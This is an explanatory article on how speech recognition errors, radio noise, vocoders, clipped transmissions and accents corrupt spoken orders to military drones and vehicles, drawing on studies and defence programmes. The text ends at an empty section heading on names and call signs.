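# Speech recognition errors and invented transcripts in spoken military orders to machines

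## How a spoken order reaches a machine

Voice control of military machines lets a soldier direct drones, boats and ground vehicles by ordinary speech, which software converts into instructions that the vehicle's computer can execute. Most systems now in development use two programs in sequence, an arrangement called a cascade. The first program, called a recogniser, performs automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text called a transcript. The second, often a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, turns the transcript into a command.

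The weakness of a cascade is that the second program receives only the transcript, not the sound. Noise, a bad radio link or an unfamiliar accent can cause the recogniser to write the wrong word or leave one out. Some recognisers also produce fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the audio, which researchers usually call hallucination. In either case, the second program may receive readable English that looks just like a correct order.

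### From microphone to vehicle

Suppose an operator says, "Bravo two, hold at Line Amber until fourteen fifty." Bravo two is the call sign of one vehicle, Line Amber is a line planners have drawn on a shared map, and fourteen fifty is 2:50 p.m. The table follows the order through a cascade that begins with a radio link.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Speech and background noise together, as pressure waves | A digital recording, thousands of samples per second |
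| Push-to-talk radio | The recording, but only while the speaker holds the button down | Speech at a low data rate, after compression by a vocoder; the receiver rebuilds the sound |
| Recogniser | The rebuilt sound | The transcript: "bravo two hold at line amber until fourteen fifty" |
| Language model | The transcript, usually with a list of vehicles, the names on the map and the current time | A structured command: vehicle = Bravo 2, action = hold, place = Line Amber, until = 14:50 |
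| Vehicle software | The structured command | A route and a stopping point, then steering and motor signals; status reports go back to the operator |

Vehicle software can act on a spoken order only after it is converted into an action from a fixed list, with a value for each detail the action requires, such as which vehicle, where, and until when. Once every detail has a valid value, the software can execute the command, but nothing in the command shows whether the speaker meant those values.

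A recogniser typically scores many candidate words against each stretch of sound, so at the end of this order "fifty" might score 0.5 and "fifteen" 0.4. A plain transcript contains only the highest-scoring word. The near tie would be a useful warning, but it is lost unless the designers pass the scores along.

Where the recogniser runs affects what the radio link has to carry. In March 2025 Military Times watched a demonstration of Anura, a voice-control program from the American company Primordial Labs. The operator spoke through a headset and a push-to-talk radio, and the program was on board the small quadcopters, so the speech seems to have crossed a radio link before Anura processed it. *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg* (Łysoń, 2026) describes another demonstration, with the Black Hornet micro-drone, in which the soldier wore the computer. If recognition happens on the soldier, the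 link to the drone can carry a structured command instead of speech. Ordinary error-checking codes can detect damaged bits in a command, but they offer no comparable check on whether a recogniser will transcribe degraded speech correctly.

The program after the recogniser need not be a language model. USC ICT's *U.S. Army Research Enables Conversational AI Between Soldiers, Robot* describes JUDI, a dialogue system that interprets a soldier's intent with a statistical classifier, which sorts each utterance into one of a set of categories. The researchers trained it on a small set of conversations in which human experimenters stood in for the robot's autonomy. Older voice systems made users memorise set phrases. Lee Ritholtz, chief executive of Primordial Labs, told Military Times that this approach was "doomed to fail", because people express the same intent in many different ways. He is probably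 right about the users, but a system with forty permitted phrases can reject everything else, including most of the nonsense that a bad recording produces. Accepting any phrasing leaves a system with much weaker grounds for rejecting anything.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). A scorer lines up the transcript with the words the speaker actually said, choosing the alignment that needs the fewest changes, and counts S substitutions (one word in place of another), D deletions (missing words) and I insertions (extra words). With N for the number of words spoken:

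WER = (S + D + I) / N

The order to Bravo two has nine words. Suppose the transcript reads "Bravo two, hold at Amber until the fourteen fifteen". The recogniser has deleted "line", inserted "the" and substituted "fifteen" for "fifty", so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 9, or 33 per cent. The deletion and the insertion do no harm, provided the map has only one Amber, but the substitution ends the wait 35 minutes early.

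The formula gives all of these errors the same weight. Each transcript below contains exactly one error and scores 1/9, about 11 per cent.

| Transcript | Error | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo two, hold at the Line Amber until fourteen fifty | Insertion of "the" | None |
| Bravo two, hold at Line Ember until fourteen fifty | Substitution for "Amber" | None if the software finds the nearest name on the map; otherwise it should reject the order |
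| Bravo, hold at Line Amber until fourteen fifty | Deletion of "two" | The order may now apply to every Bravo vehicle |
| Bravo two, hold at Line Amber until fourteen fifteen | Substitution for "fifty" | The wait ends 35 minutes early |
| Bravo two, hold at Line Amber until fourteen | Deletion of "fifty" | The wait ends at 14:00, which may already have passed |

A transcript with a higher word error rate (WER) can be safer than one with a lower rate. In a nine-word order, three stray instances of "the" produce a WER of 33 per cent and leave the order's meaning intact, while transcribing "fifty" as "fifteen" produces a WER of 11 per cent and changes what the vehicle does.

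Many orders can also contain errors even when the average word error rate is low. If each word had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 37 per cent of nine-word orders would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95⁹). Real errors tend to cluster in the worst recordings, so the true share is usually lower, but still well above 5 per cent unless the clustering is extreme.

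When nobody speaks, N, the number of words spoken, is zero, so the WER is undefined. If a recogniser writes a complete sentence over an open, silent channel, the WER for that recording cannot measure the error.

### Why armed forces want voice

The main argument for voice control is that it frees soldiers' hands and eyes. The U.S. Army's *Army research enables conversational AI between Soldiers, robots* contrasts today's "heads-down, hands-full" joystick operation with spoken control, which lets soldiers direct one or more robots while watching their surroundings. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* adds that most people talk faster than they type, especially under stress, and that troops in combat want their hands on a weapon.

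Remote control usually takes at least one trained operator per drone. Ritholtz argued to Military Times that a thousand people cannot steer a thousand drones, and that screens also fail as the objects multiply, because no designer can build enough menus and buttons to express every constraint an operator might want to set. A sentence can carry several constraints at once. Łysoń's example is an order to follow vehicle seven from the south-east and keep 50 metres away.

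Crews are also shrinking. According to Łysoń, the XM30, the planned successor to the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, is designed for a crew of two instead of three, and the next Abrams tank, the M1E3, is to have three soldiers instead of four. The remaining crew members take on the missing soldier's work and also have to supervise drones and sensors.

All of this seems a persuasive reason to try voice, but a weaker reason to expect it to work, because soldiers who cannot spare a hand are often in loud and frightening situations. Breaking Defense judged in January 2026 that voice was probably the hardest part of the Pentagon's project, and that spoken communication with AI still lagged behind text. Controlling many vehicles at once also makes mistakes more serious, since one wrong word can move a whole formation.

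### Who is building these systems

The most prominent public effort is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which the US Department of War (the Pentagon) launched on 13 January 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announces up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent into action by machines, whether the commander speaks, types or uses touch ("haptic input"). The software has to work with any make of vehicle. Companies had until 25 January to enter. They compete in a series of increasingly difficult sprints and must complete each one to take part in the next.

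The sample orders in the guidance to companies, as reported by Breaking Defense, include "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation. Another tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and await further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". These orders are harder for a speech recogniser than they look. The numbers in the first determine which boats move, and the condition in the second depends on the word "unless".

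According to the guidance, the sprints would take about six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Department announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), names no winners and reports that results will become public when the challenge is complete. OpenAI reportedly has a role in the challenge. US special operations forces have their own voice-control specification. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* mentions Hivemind, from the defence company Shield AI, and Palantir's Gotham as existing products that could support an orchestrator.

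Anura has the longer public record. Ritholtz and Adrian Pope, both formerly of Lockheed Martin, founded its maker, Primordial Labs, in 2021. At the 2025 demonstration in Virginia, a quadcopter obeyed a spoken order to climb to 125 feet and move 50 metres north of a soccer goal. Ritholtz told Military Times that Anura works out the intent, breaks it into a sequence of instructions, feeds them to the robot, tracks their progress and adjusts them along the way. He also said that the product used no large language models and ran entirely locally.

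That statement is from March 2025 and may not describe later versions. If it still holds, Anura avoids whatever errors a language model would add when interpreting a transcript. It can still make recognition errors, because any program that starts from speech has to work out which words the speaker used.

On 7 October 2026 Primordial Labs (2026) announced a "master teaming agreement" with General Dynamics Land Systems, the maker of the Abrams tank. In its headline, Primordial promised to bring natural language control to combat vehicles. Singsit (2026), in *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control*, reported more modestly that the companies had agreed to explore the idea. Łysoń lists the Abrams, the Stryker troop carrier and the XM30 as candidates, and adds that the first uses are to exclude firing weapons and operating fire-control systems. A soldier might instead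 switch radio networks, choose a camera, prepare a report or send out a drone. Spider's Web's *Abrams dostanie głos. Załoga będzie wydawać rozkazy dronom* (2026) describes a broader ambition, in which the soldier states a goal and its limits and the software divides the tasks among the vehicle's subsystems and its drones.

Separately, the US Army is working on vehicles that manoeuvre by themselves on spoken orders. The requirements Łysoń lists include driving off-road at about 32 kilometres per hour, withdrawing to a rally point, changing position after firing and controlling the position of the turret. Spoken orders may therefore come to be used with weapons, although Anura's first uses exclude them.

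A Russian system appeared in the same week as the General Dynamics agreement. A company at Ushkuynik, a research and production centre, presented it at a national drone congress in St Petersburg. CNews' *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА* (2026) likened it to the Pentagon's project and noted that the developer's name was not public. The operator speaks or types into an app that controls groups of air and ground vehicles. According to Миронов's *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса* (2026), the system recognises and checks the order, analyses whether the vehicles can carry out the task, divides the mission among them, and waits for the operator to confirm the start.

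That confirmation may be the most valuable step, depending on what the operator sees. The analysis of ability would not catch the errors in the table above, since a vehicle can wait until 14:15 as easily as until 14:50.

None of these accounts describes routine operational use. Anura has come furthest. Primordial Labs has tried it on Skydio, Teal and Black Hornet drones, and committed to supplying at least 8,000 licences to Army units in 2025. Łysoń names the 10th Mountain Division and the 3rd Infantry Division among the company's partners, but notes that the licences were for tests and experiments, so the figure is weak evidence of how many soldiers rely on the software. Łysoń also reports that language processing and autonomous movement have separately reached technology readiness level 6, which means each has been demonstrated in relevant conditions. Level 9 means proven in operation.

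The Orchestrator entries are prototypes in a contest with no published results, and the use of Anura in the Abrams is still a plan. FleetOwner's *American Rheinmetall secures contract for autonomous hybrid UGVs supporting U.S. Army sustainment* (2026) names Primordial Labs as a partner on autonomous supply vehicles, a project that is somewhat firmer because it has a contract. The Ushkuynik developers have shown their system in public, but Life.ru's *Сказал — передал команду* (2026) notes that they did not say when it will be introduced or how many vehicles it can control at once.

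Almost everything known about how well these products work comes from the people selling or commissioning them. Neither the Defense Innovation Unit's launch notice nor Military Times' account of the Anura demonstration contains an error rate. The available measurements come from civilian speech, police radio and aviation, and how far they apply to military orders is a matter of judgment.

### Working without a network

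An assistant that depends on a distant server stops working when the link fails, and an enemy with jammers will try to jam it. This is why Anura does all its processing locally, as Spider's Web explains, and why *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* (Szondy, 2026) presents offline operation as a feature of the tank version. The Orchestrator guidance is less strict, requiring software that copes with intermittent connections and warning that the software "may also eventually" have to run without the cloud.

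A model used offline has to fit into the memory of a computer that a soldier can carry or a vehicle can power, which limits its size. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Seven billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up 14 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts that to 3.5 gigabytes but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, which requires a server. The recogniser and the language model have to fit into the same memory.

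Speed is another constraint. A language model writes its output in small pieces, and for each piece the computer normally has to read all the parameters the model uses. A portable machine that reads 100 gigabytes per second can read the 3.5-gigabyte model about 29 times a second, so a structured command of 40 pieces takes roughly a second and a half. The same command takes nearly six seconds with the 14-gigabyte version, which is a long wait when the order is for a vehicle to stop. These limits still apply in a tank, but they are looser because a tank has more room and electrical power for computers than an infantryman does.

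Smaller recognisers generally make more errors than larger ones from the same family, and the gap tends to widen on difficult audio. If a company passes its sprints in the Orchestrator challenge with large cloud models and later has to fit the product onto a portable computer, any error rates the challenge publishes will probably be lower than those of the version soldiers get.

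## Radio channels, battlefield noise and clipped transmissions

The order to Bravo two can be damaged at every stage before it reaches the recogniser. In a US Army War College paper, *Advancing Noise Robust Automatic Speech Recognition for Command and Control Applications*, Bass (2006) sorts the unwanted sound into ambient, channel and processing noise. The damage compounds because each stage works on the previous stage's output. For example, a vocoder that handles a voice well in quiet surroundings can fail on the same voice next to a diesel engine.

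### Background noise

Engineers express the strength of speech against noise as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

Speech with 100 times the power of the noise has an SNR of 20 dB. The SNR is 10 dB at 10 times the power, 0 dB at equal power, and about −3 dB at half the power. Halving the distance between lips and microphone roughly quadruples the speech power and so adds about 6 dB, which is why crews in loud vehicles wear boom microphones close to the mouth.

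Noise hides weak, brief consonants such as f, s, t and th before it hides vowels, which carry most of the power in speech. "Five" and "nine" share a vowel, as do "hold" and "roll", so a listener who hears only the vowel cannot tell the words in either pair apart. The end of "don't" is also weak, and without it the word can be heard as "do".

*Performance Assessment of DynaSpeak Speech Recognition System on Inflight Databases* (Barry and Williamson, 2004) reports tests of an older recogniser on speech from eleven pilots. The pilots read out prompts such as "show radar" and "delete nrp 4 3" in a quiet room, in a parked OV-10A aircraft and in flight. The average signal-to-noise ratio was about 25 dB in the room and 7 dB in spiral dives at 3g, so the speech went from about 285 times the power of the noise to between five and six times. The word error rate rose from 0.65 per cent on the ground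 to 2.45 per cent in the air.

These excellent results probably overstate how well the technology works. The recogniser could output only sentences that a small fixed grammar allowed, and the pilots were reading instead of composing orders. Barry and Williamson also tried many settings on the recordings and reported the best one without confirming it on separate recordings.

Signal-to-noise ratio alone does not fully predict error rates. In the 3g dives, two pilots had nearly the same ratio, −3.2 and −2.7 dB. Their error rates were 18 and 4 per cent with one version of the recogniser, and 42 and 6 per cent with another. Something about the first pilot's voice or microphone under that force affected the error rates more than the noise level did.

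Two years later, Bass put the minimum acceptable SNR for commercial recognisers at about 10 dB and judged that systems of the time could work in harsh noise only with a limited set of commands. The flight tests fit that judgment, since most pilots got good results below 10 dB with a restricted grammar.

### Narrow bandwidth and overload

Military and emergency radios carry only part of the voice's frequency range. According to *RADE for Land Mobile Radio* (Rowe and Bece, 2025), a conventional digital handset takes speech with a bandwidth of around 3 kHz and samples it 8,000 times a second, which is too slow to represent frequencies above 4 kHz. Long-range high-frequency (HF) radio is narrower still. A simulation in *RADE* (2025), a related paper on HF links, kept only frequencies from 300 to 2,700 Hz.

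Most of the energy in an s lies above 4 kHz, so a narrow channel removes much of what distinguishes it from an f. Telephone engineers knew this more than a century ago. *Symposium on Speech Communication Metrics and Human Performance* (Nixon, 1995), a US Air Force volume, retells the physicist Lord Rayleigh's observation that "one, two, three, four, sive, fix" sounded perfectly normal over the telephone. People use context to fill in lost sounds, but a grid reference supplies almost none, because any digit can follow any other.

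A frightened operator shouting into a microphone two centimetres away can overload the electronics, because the peaks of the sound wave exceed the largest value they can represent. In a 16-bit recording that value is 32,767, so a peak that should have measured 50,000 is recorded as 32,767 and the top of the wave goes flat. This adds frequencies that were not in the voice, some of them in the same range as the weak consonants. Vowels overload first because they are loudest.

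Radios also compress the loudness range to keep quiet syllables audible. In Rowe and Bece's simulation of analogue FM radio, this compression cut the gap between peak and average power from 15 dB to 8 dB. Compression also tends to amplify engine noise between words.

### Vocoders

Uncompressed speech at telephone quality takes 128,000 bits per second (8,000 samples of 16 bits). MELP, the type of vocoder used in NATO's standard for secure voice, takes 2,400. It cuts the speech into frames of 22.5 milliseconds and sends a 54-bit description of each one instead of the sound wave. The description covers the shape of the spectrum, the loudness, the pitch and whether the vocal cords were vibrating, and the receiver synthesises a new voice from it.

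A speech vocoder encodes its input as a single human voice, even when that input is a mixture of speech and engine noise. It may take the pitch from the engine's hum or mark a hissing consonant as voiced.

*Speech Quality Factors for Traditional and Neural-Based Low Bit Rate Vocoders* (2020) compared several vocoders by feeding their output to Google's speech-to-text service, and MELP at 2,400 bits per second gave the worst error rates. Rowe and Bece ran a similar comparison with Whisper, OpenAI's open-source recogniser, using 500 samples of read audiobooks passed through simulated radios. Codec 2, a conventional vocoder, ran at 3,200 bits per second with no transmission errors and gave about the same word error rate (WER) as analogue FM on a strong signal. A newer neural vocoder did better, and in the HF experiments its WER came very close to that of unprocessed speech. The errors therefore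 seem to come more from older vocoder designs than from compression itself, but armed forces replace their radios slowly, so those designs will probably remain in use for some time.

In *Robust Speech Recognition over Narrowband Communications Channels in Tactical Battlefield Environments*, George, Goodman and colleagues describe a system that let commanders query a headquarters database by voice, through a military vocoder on a tactical link. They say earlier attempts had failed, and call their own system's performance "quite good" even with battlefield noise. But a failed query does less harm than a failed order, because the commander can see that the answer makes no sense and ask again.

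### Fading and bit errors

A radio signal usually reaches a moving vehicle along several paths at once, after bouncing off buildings and hills. The copies reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. At 450 MHz the wavelength is about 67 centimetres, so a vehicle at 60 km/h can pass through dozens of these weak spots every second.

Speech over analogue FM worsens slowly as the signal weakens, then quickly below a threshold. In Rowe and Bece's model, each decibel of lost signal lowers the SNR by one decibel until the SNR falls to 12 dB, and by three decibels after that. Digital radios add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors, which keeps speech clean for longer but makes the failure more sudden. In *RADE*, a digital HF mode collapsed at about −2 dB, where its error correction broke down, while analogue speech faded gradually. An operator on a digital link may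 therefore get little warning before the channel becomes unusable.

*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how bit errors affect a recogniser. A synthetic female voice read 60 New Jersey number plates in the NATO alphabet ("Kilo", "Tango"). The researchers encoded the recordings in either P.25 Phase 2, a digital standard for American emergency services, or AMR wideband, a mobile-phone format, then corrupted the data with bursts of bit errors of six sizes. Twenty-nine people hired online transcribed the plates, as did Google's recogniser and two sizes of Whisper.

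People beat Google's recogniser in every condition. Whisper statistically matched people only at the smallest burst setting, and fell further behind as the bursts grew. One caption in the paper indicates the smallest setting had no bit errors, although the text describes bursts of one bit. If the caption is right, Whisper matched people only on an undamaged channel.

The test was easier for the machines than transcribing a military order would be. The voice was clear and free of background noise. Every plate had the same format, and a small program converted each transcribed word into the most similar word in the NATO alphabet, so a mangled "Tengo" would still count as "Tango". The human listeners were members of the public. Trained radio operators would probably have done better, which would widen the gap.

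The vocoder's effect was less consistent. People did better with AMR wideband at every burst size. Whisper did better with P.25 when the bursts were small and with AMR wideband when they were large, so the radio that sounds best to soldiers is not necessarily best for a recogniser.

### Clipped transmissions

Push-to-talk radios lose words at the start and end of a message. Some speakers start talking before they have fully pressed the button, or release it during the last word. The radio also needs time to switch from receiving to transmitting, and on shared networks it first has to obtain a free channel. At five syllables per second, a 300-millisecond delay removes a syllable and a half. Voice activity detectors (VADs), which decide whether a stretch of audio contains speech, can also clip an order if they mistake a soft opening consonant for noise.

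Clipping matters because speakers put important words near the start and end of an order. A typical order begins with the call sign, any "do not" comes near the beginning, and a number often comes last. The examples below are constructed, but each requires the loss of only one or two syllables.

| Order as spoken | Part the radio drops | Plausible transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo two, hold at Line Amber | "Bravo" | To hold at Line Amber | The order names no vehicle |
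| Alpha six, return to base | "Al-" | Four six, return to base | The order may go to another vehicle |
| Do not cross Line Amber | "Do not" | Cross Line Amber | The order reverses |
| Disengage | "Dis-" | Engage | The order reverses |
| Climb to one five zero | "zero" | Climb to one five | The drone aims for 15 instead of 150 |
| Hold until fourteen fifty | "-ty" | Hold until fourteen fifteen | The wait ends 35 minutes early |

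In the third, fourth and fifth rows, the recogniser correctly transcribes what the radio delivered, so a better recogniser would not help.

The second and sixth rows depend on how recognisers choose words. In the classical design, the recogniser picks the words that maximise

P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how common they are in the training text. Suppose the radio cuts off the last order after "fif". The fragment fits "fifty" and "fifteen" equally well, say 0.3 each. If "fourteen fifteen" has a probability of 0.002 in the training text and "fourteen fifty" has 0.001, the scores are 0.0006 and 0.0003. The recogniser therefore chooses "fifteen", although the sound fits "fifty" just as well. The accurate transcript, "fourteen fif", scores lower than both because that string almost never occurs in text.

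Whisper and similar recognisers compute both factors together, in one network that predicts each piece of text from the sound and the text it has already produced. The effect is much the same, because when the sound is weaker, the output still depends more on what people usually say. For most recognisers that means what civilians usually say, and an order like "hold at Line Amber" is rare in civilian text.

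### Recordings from working radios

Laboratory tests vary one fault at a time. The best public evidence on the combined effect of several faults comes from *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, for which Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) assembled 62,080 Chicago police transmissions, totalling 46.2 hours and all transcribed by hand. The transmissions average 2.7 seconds, and many contain little more than a call sign and an acknowledgement, so they are closer in length and content to orders to a vehicle than most speech collections are.

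The researchers tested recognisers as supplied, then fine-tuned some of them by continuing their training on recordings from the police channels.

| Transcriber | Training on police radio | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | None | 50.8% |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT | None | 47.5% |
| Nvidia Conformer CTC | 33 hours | 27.3% |
| One person checked against another | Not applicable | 26–29% (median) |

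Even after fine-tuning, the word error rate is 27.3 per cent, or about two and a half errors in a nine-word order. For comparison, an earlier version of Whisper has a rate of 2.7 per cent on audiobooks.

The human figure shows how hard the recordings are, and annotators marked at least one stretch as unintelligible in about 13 per cent of transmissions. But the human figure does not show that the fine-tuned recogniser is as good as a person. It measures disagreement between two people, either of whom may be wrong, and some of that disagreement comes from spelling. The people also had context because they worked through long stretches of audio, while the recognisers received one transmission at a time.

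Many of the errors involved numbers. Whisper large-v3 often wrote "twenty" for "two", "thirty" for "three" and "sixty" for "six". Some of these errors may come from the scoring. If an officer says "two four" and Whisper writes "24", software that spells out numbers will produce "twenty four", which counts as an error even though the digits are right. Scoring does not explain some of the fine-tuned recogniser's common errors, such as "six" for "two" and "eleven" for "seven", which would send the wrong boat.

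On the development recordings, Whisper large-v3 inserted 14 extra words for every 100 spoken, while one of Nvidia's models inserted about 3 but left out 28. Neither model family can mark a passage as unintelligible. The researchers built smaller recognisers that could, but these often marked the wrong passages.

Short transmissions and those with poor audio had somewhat higher error rates, but both relationships were weak. A neural network estimated the audio quality, which may have made the link with audio quality look weaker than it was. Still, the large gain from fine-tuning suggests that unfamiliar speech was at least as big a problem as bad sound.

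Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling collected 85 minutes of speech from a flight simulator and 130 minutes of interviews with pilots, in a mixture of German and English, for *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025). The largest Whisper model initially had a word error rate of 68.5 per cent. Standardising spelling, numbers and compound words in the transcripts reduced this to 52 per cent without any change to the recogniser, so a good part of the original figure came from formatting differences. Fine-tuning then reduced it to 26.3 per cent, which the researchers still consider too high for reliable use.

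Before fine-tuning, the word error rate was about 24 per cent on the interviews and between 43 and 65 per cent on the simulator scenarios. The recordings involved no radio link or real aircraft, so the gap must come from the way pilots talk while working, overlapping voices and whatever noise the simulator made. The test set was small (40 clips of up to 30 seconds), and the speakers were all middle-aged men.

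Dargis, Znotins and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using real operational radio traffic in Latvian. They tested adapted versions of Whisper and MMS, another multilingual recogniser, and found that they performed substantially worse on the radio recordings than on standard Latvian benchmarks. They attribute most of the errors to the mismatch between radio speech and the training data, and a smaller share to damaged sound. This study, the most recent, suggests that the problem has persisted through several generations of recogniser, at least in a language with few speakers.

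As with police radio, an off-the-shelf recogniser will probably do badly on military radio, and training it on a few dozen hours of real recordings will probably help a great deal. The police error rates carry over less well. Orders to machines may be more regular than police conversation, which would lower the rates, but an armoured vehicle is much louder than most patrol cars, which would raise them.

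### Cleaning the audio first

Dargis and colleagues tried several methods of speech enhancement, software that removes noise before the audio reaches the recogniser. Some made the radio traffic sound better to people, but they did little for the transcripts and often made them worse. Only voice activity detection helped consistently. It discards the stretches without speech and leaves the rest of the audio unchanged.

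*When De-noising Hurts* (2025) found the same result with medical recordings. In the worst case, with artificial hiss and Google's Gemini as the recogniser, enhancement raised a meaning-based error rate from 11 to 58 per cent. The paper offers two explanations. Modern recognisers have already trained on large amounts of noisy audio, so enhancement may remove faint cues that they use. Enhancement also leaves artefacts that people do not notice, such as smeared frequencies and small breaks in the sound, and these rarely occur in training data. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) makes a similar case about using SAM-Audio, a newer and more general tool for separating sounds, to process audio before Whisper transcribes it.

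This evidence is fairly strong for moderate noise. None of these studies tested noise like that inside a tank, which can reach 110 decibels or more. There, the recogniser may get so little clear speech that even crude filtering helps. The studies also aren't evidence against better microphones, which keep noise out of the recording. Inventors were patenting noise-cancelling microphones for aircraft by 1917, and the approach still has no obvious drawback for a recogniser.

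### Conditions without public measurements

Several of the conditions that matter most in combat appear to have no published error rates for current recognisers.

Gunfire is the clearest gap in the testing. A shot is far louder than a voice and lasts a few thousandths of a second. It can overload the microphone, and an automatic volume control may then turn the input down for the next syllable or two. Tests with steady engine noise or hiss provide little information about either effect.

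The closest work to jamming is *Noise-Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, which describes a recogniser for speech with radio interference and reports a character error rate of 0.3163, or nearly one character in three. Jamming is probably harder to handle than accidental interference because an enemy can choose the frequency and timing. There is some public research on military HF radio. *Analyzing the Impact of HF-Specific Signal Degradation on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) examines it for radio reconnaissance, where analysts extract information from large volumes of recorded speech and can tolerate some errors that would be unacceptable in orders to a vehicle.

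The 2020 comparison using MELP, a military vocoder, tested the Google service of that time. Recognisers have improved a lot since, and nobody seems to have published a test of a current one on MELP speech with vehicle noise and bit errors together, or on clipped transmissions. Janak and colleagues built a test system that can vary the push-to-talk delay, but they report no results for different delays.

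Armed forces and their suppliers may well have measured all of this privately. They could test it cheaply by playing recorded orders through real radios and counting how often the system gets the vehicle, action and values right.

### What poor speech does to human crews

The US Army has studied a similar problem with human listeners. In *The Effects of Speech Intelligibility on Crew Performance*, Peters and Garinther (1990) put 30 tank crews in an M1A1 simulator and degraded the intercom between commander and gunner. Each mission had four targets (a tank, a truck, a helicopter and a group of soldiers), and the commander told the gunner which one to shoot and with what.

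Garinther, Whitaker and Peters later described all five experiments in the volume that Nixon compiled. A circuit switched the speech on and off 60 times a second, and the researchers adjusted the length of the gaps until the crew reached a chosen score on a listening test. The listener picks each spoken word from six that rhyme, and the score allows for guessing. Intercoms in real armoured vehicles scored between 55 and 75 per cent at the time, while the military design standard set 75 per cent as the minimum.

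In the simple gunnery missions, crews hit more than 85 per cent of targets and shot the wrong target less than 2 per cent of the time, even when intelligibility was only 50 per cent. Their performance fell sharply only when intelligibility was 25 per cent or lower.

In the longer missions, crews had to drive through three checkpoints, shoot some enemy vehicles while sparing others, and send a report. The success rate for these missions, unlike that for the shorter ones, fell almost in a straight line as intelligibility dropped, from nearly 100 per cent to about 7 per cent. Part of the reason is that every exchange in a series has to succeed. If a mission needs five exchanges and each succeeds nine times in ten, the mission succeeds only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

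The comparison is directly relevant to the choice between fixed phrases and free speech. A gunner who knows the answer is one of four targets can identify it from a fragment, much as DynaSpeak could with its small grammar. The Orchestrator's sample orders, which include conditions and named lines, are more like the longer missions.

Human crews also had help that a machine may lack. The gunner confirmed the target aloud before firing, so this check, as well as good listening, kept the rate of wrong targets low. Between 10 and 15 per cent of crews found ways to compensate for the bad intercom when situations were repeated. The listening scores cannot be converted into WER, so a designer cannot tell from these results what error rate would be safe.

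The method would transfer easily to machines, though. Keller, Ziriax and colleagues later used it with sailors in a Navy command and control setting in *Performance in noise*, again degrading speech by controlled amounts and measuring how well people did their jobs. No one appears to have published an equivalent study for a drone or vehicle that takes spoken orders, with wrong targets and missed checkpoints as the measure instead of wrong words.

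## Accents, stress and unfamiliar words

Even over a perfect radio link, some operators would get worse transcripts than others. A recogniser learns how each word can sound from recordings, and most training collections contain few examples of many accents. When a speaker's pronunciation is rare in those recordings, it matches the correct word less closely, so the recogniser can choose a more common word instead, as it did when it transcribed a clipped "fifty" as "fifteen".

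For *AI Meets Maritime Training*, Lall and Liu (2025) recorded people with various South-East Asian accents reading maritime messages in Singapore. Whisper transcribed "Brani", a local port terminal, as "brownie". Some invented numbers show how an accent can cause this kind of error. Suppose "brownie" occurs 20 times in every ten million words of training text and "Brani" once. With a familiar accent, the sound might fit "Brani" at 0.9 and "brownie" at 0.02. Multiplying fit by frequency gives 0.9 for "Brani" and 0.4 for "brownie", so the recogniser gets the name right. With an unfamiliar accent, the fit might be 0.5 and 0.1, which gives scores of 0.5 and 2. The recogniser then writes "brownie", even though the sound fits "Brani" five times better.

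### Gaps between accents

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (southern British versus Irish English) to 26 (mainstream American versus Vietnamese-accented English).

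The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap widened again with the most recent releases.

These averages probably overstate the problem for a careful buyer, because they include weak recognisers and use the worst-served accent in each set. But a newer recogniser can be much worse for some speakers. On one set, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper did for people whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda. An armed force that updates its recogniser should therefore test the new version on its own soldiers, even if the published average has improved.

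*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Dahal and Dahal, 2026) uses recordings of 57 speakers from Nepal, where the British and Indian armies recruit Gurkha soldiers. Whisper Large had a word error rate of 38.15 per cent on these recordings, compared with the 3 per cent its developer reports for audiobooks. The two figures come from different texts and scoring methods, and the Nepali volunteers used their own equipment, so accent explains only part of the difference.

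*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation systems, found about the same error rate in messages that a classifier labelled mostly South Asian English as in the rest. However, the reader had mixed accents on purpose, and a fan was running in the background of 16 of the 25 messages, so the result is weak evidence against the larger comparisons.

### Names, call signs and letters

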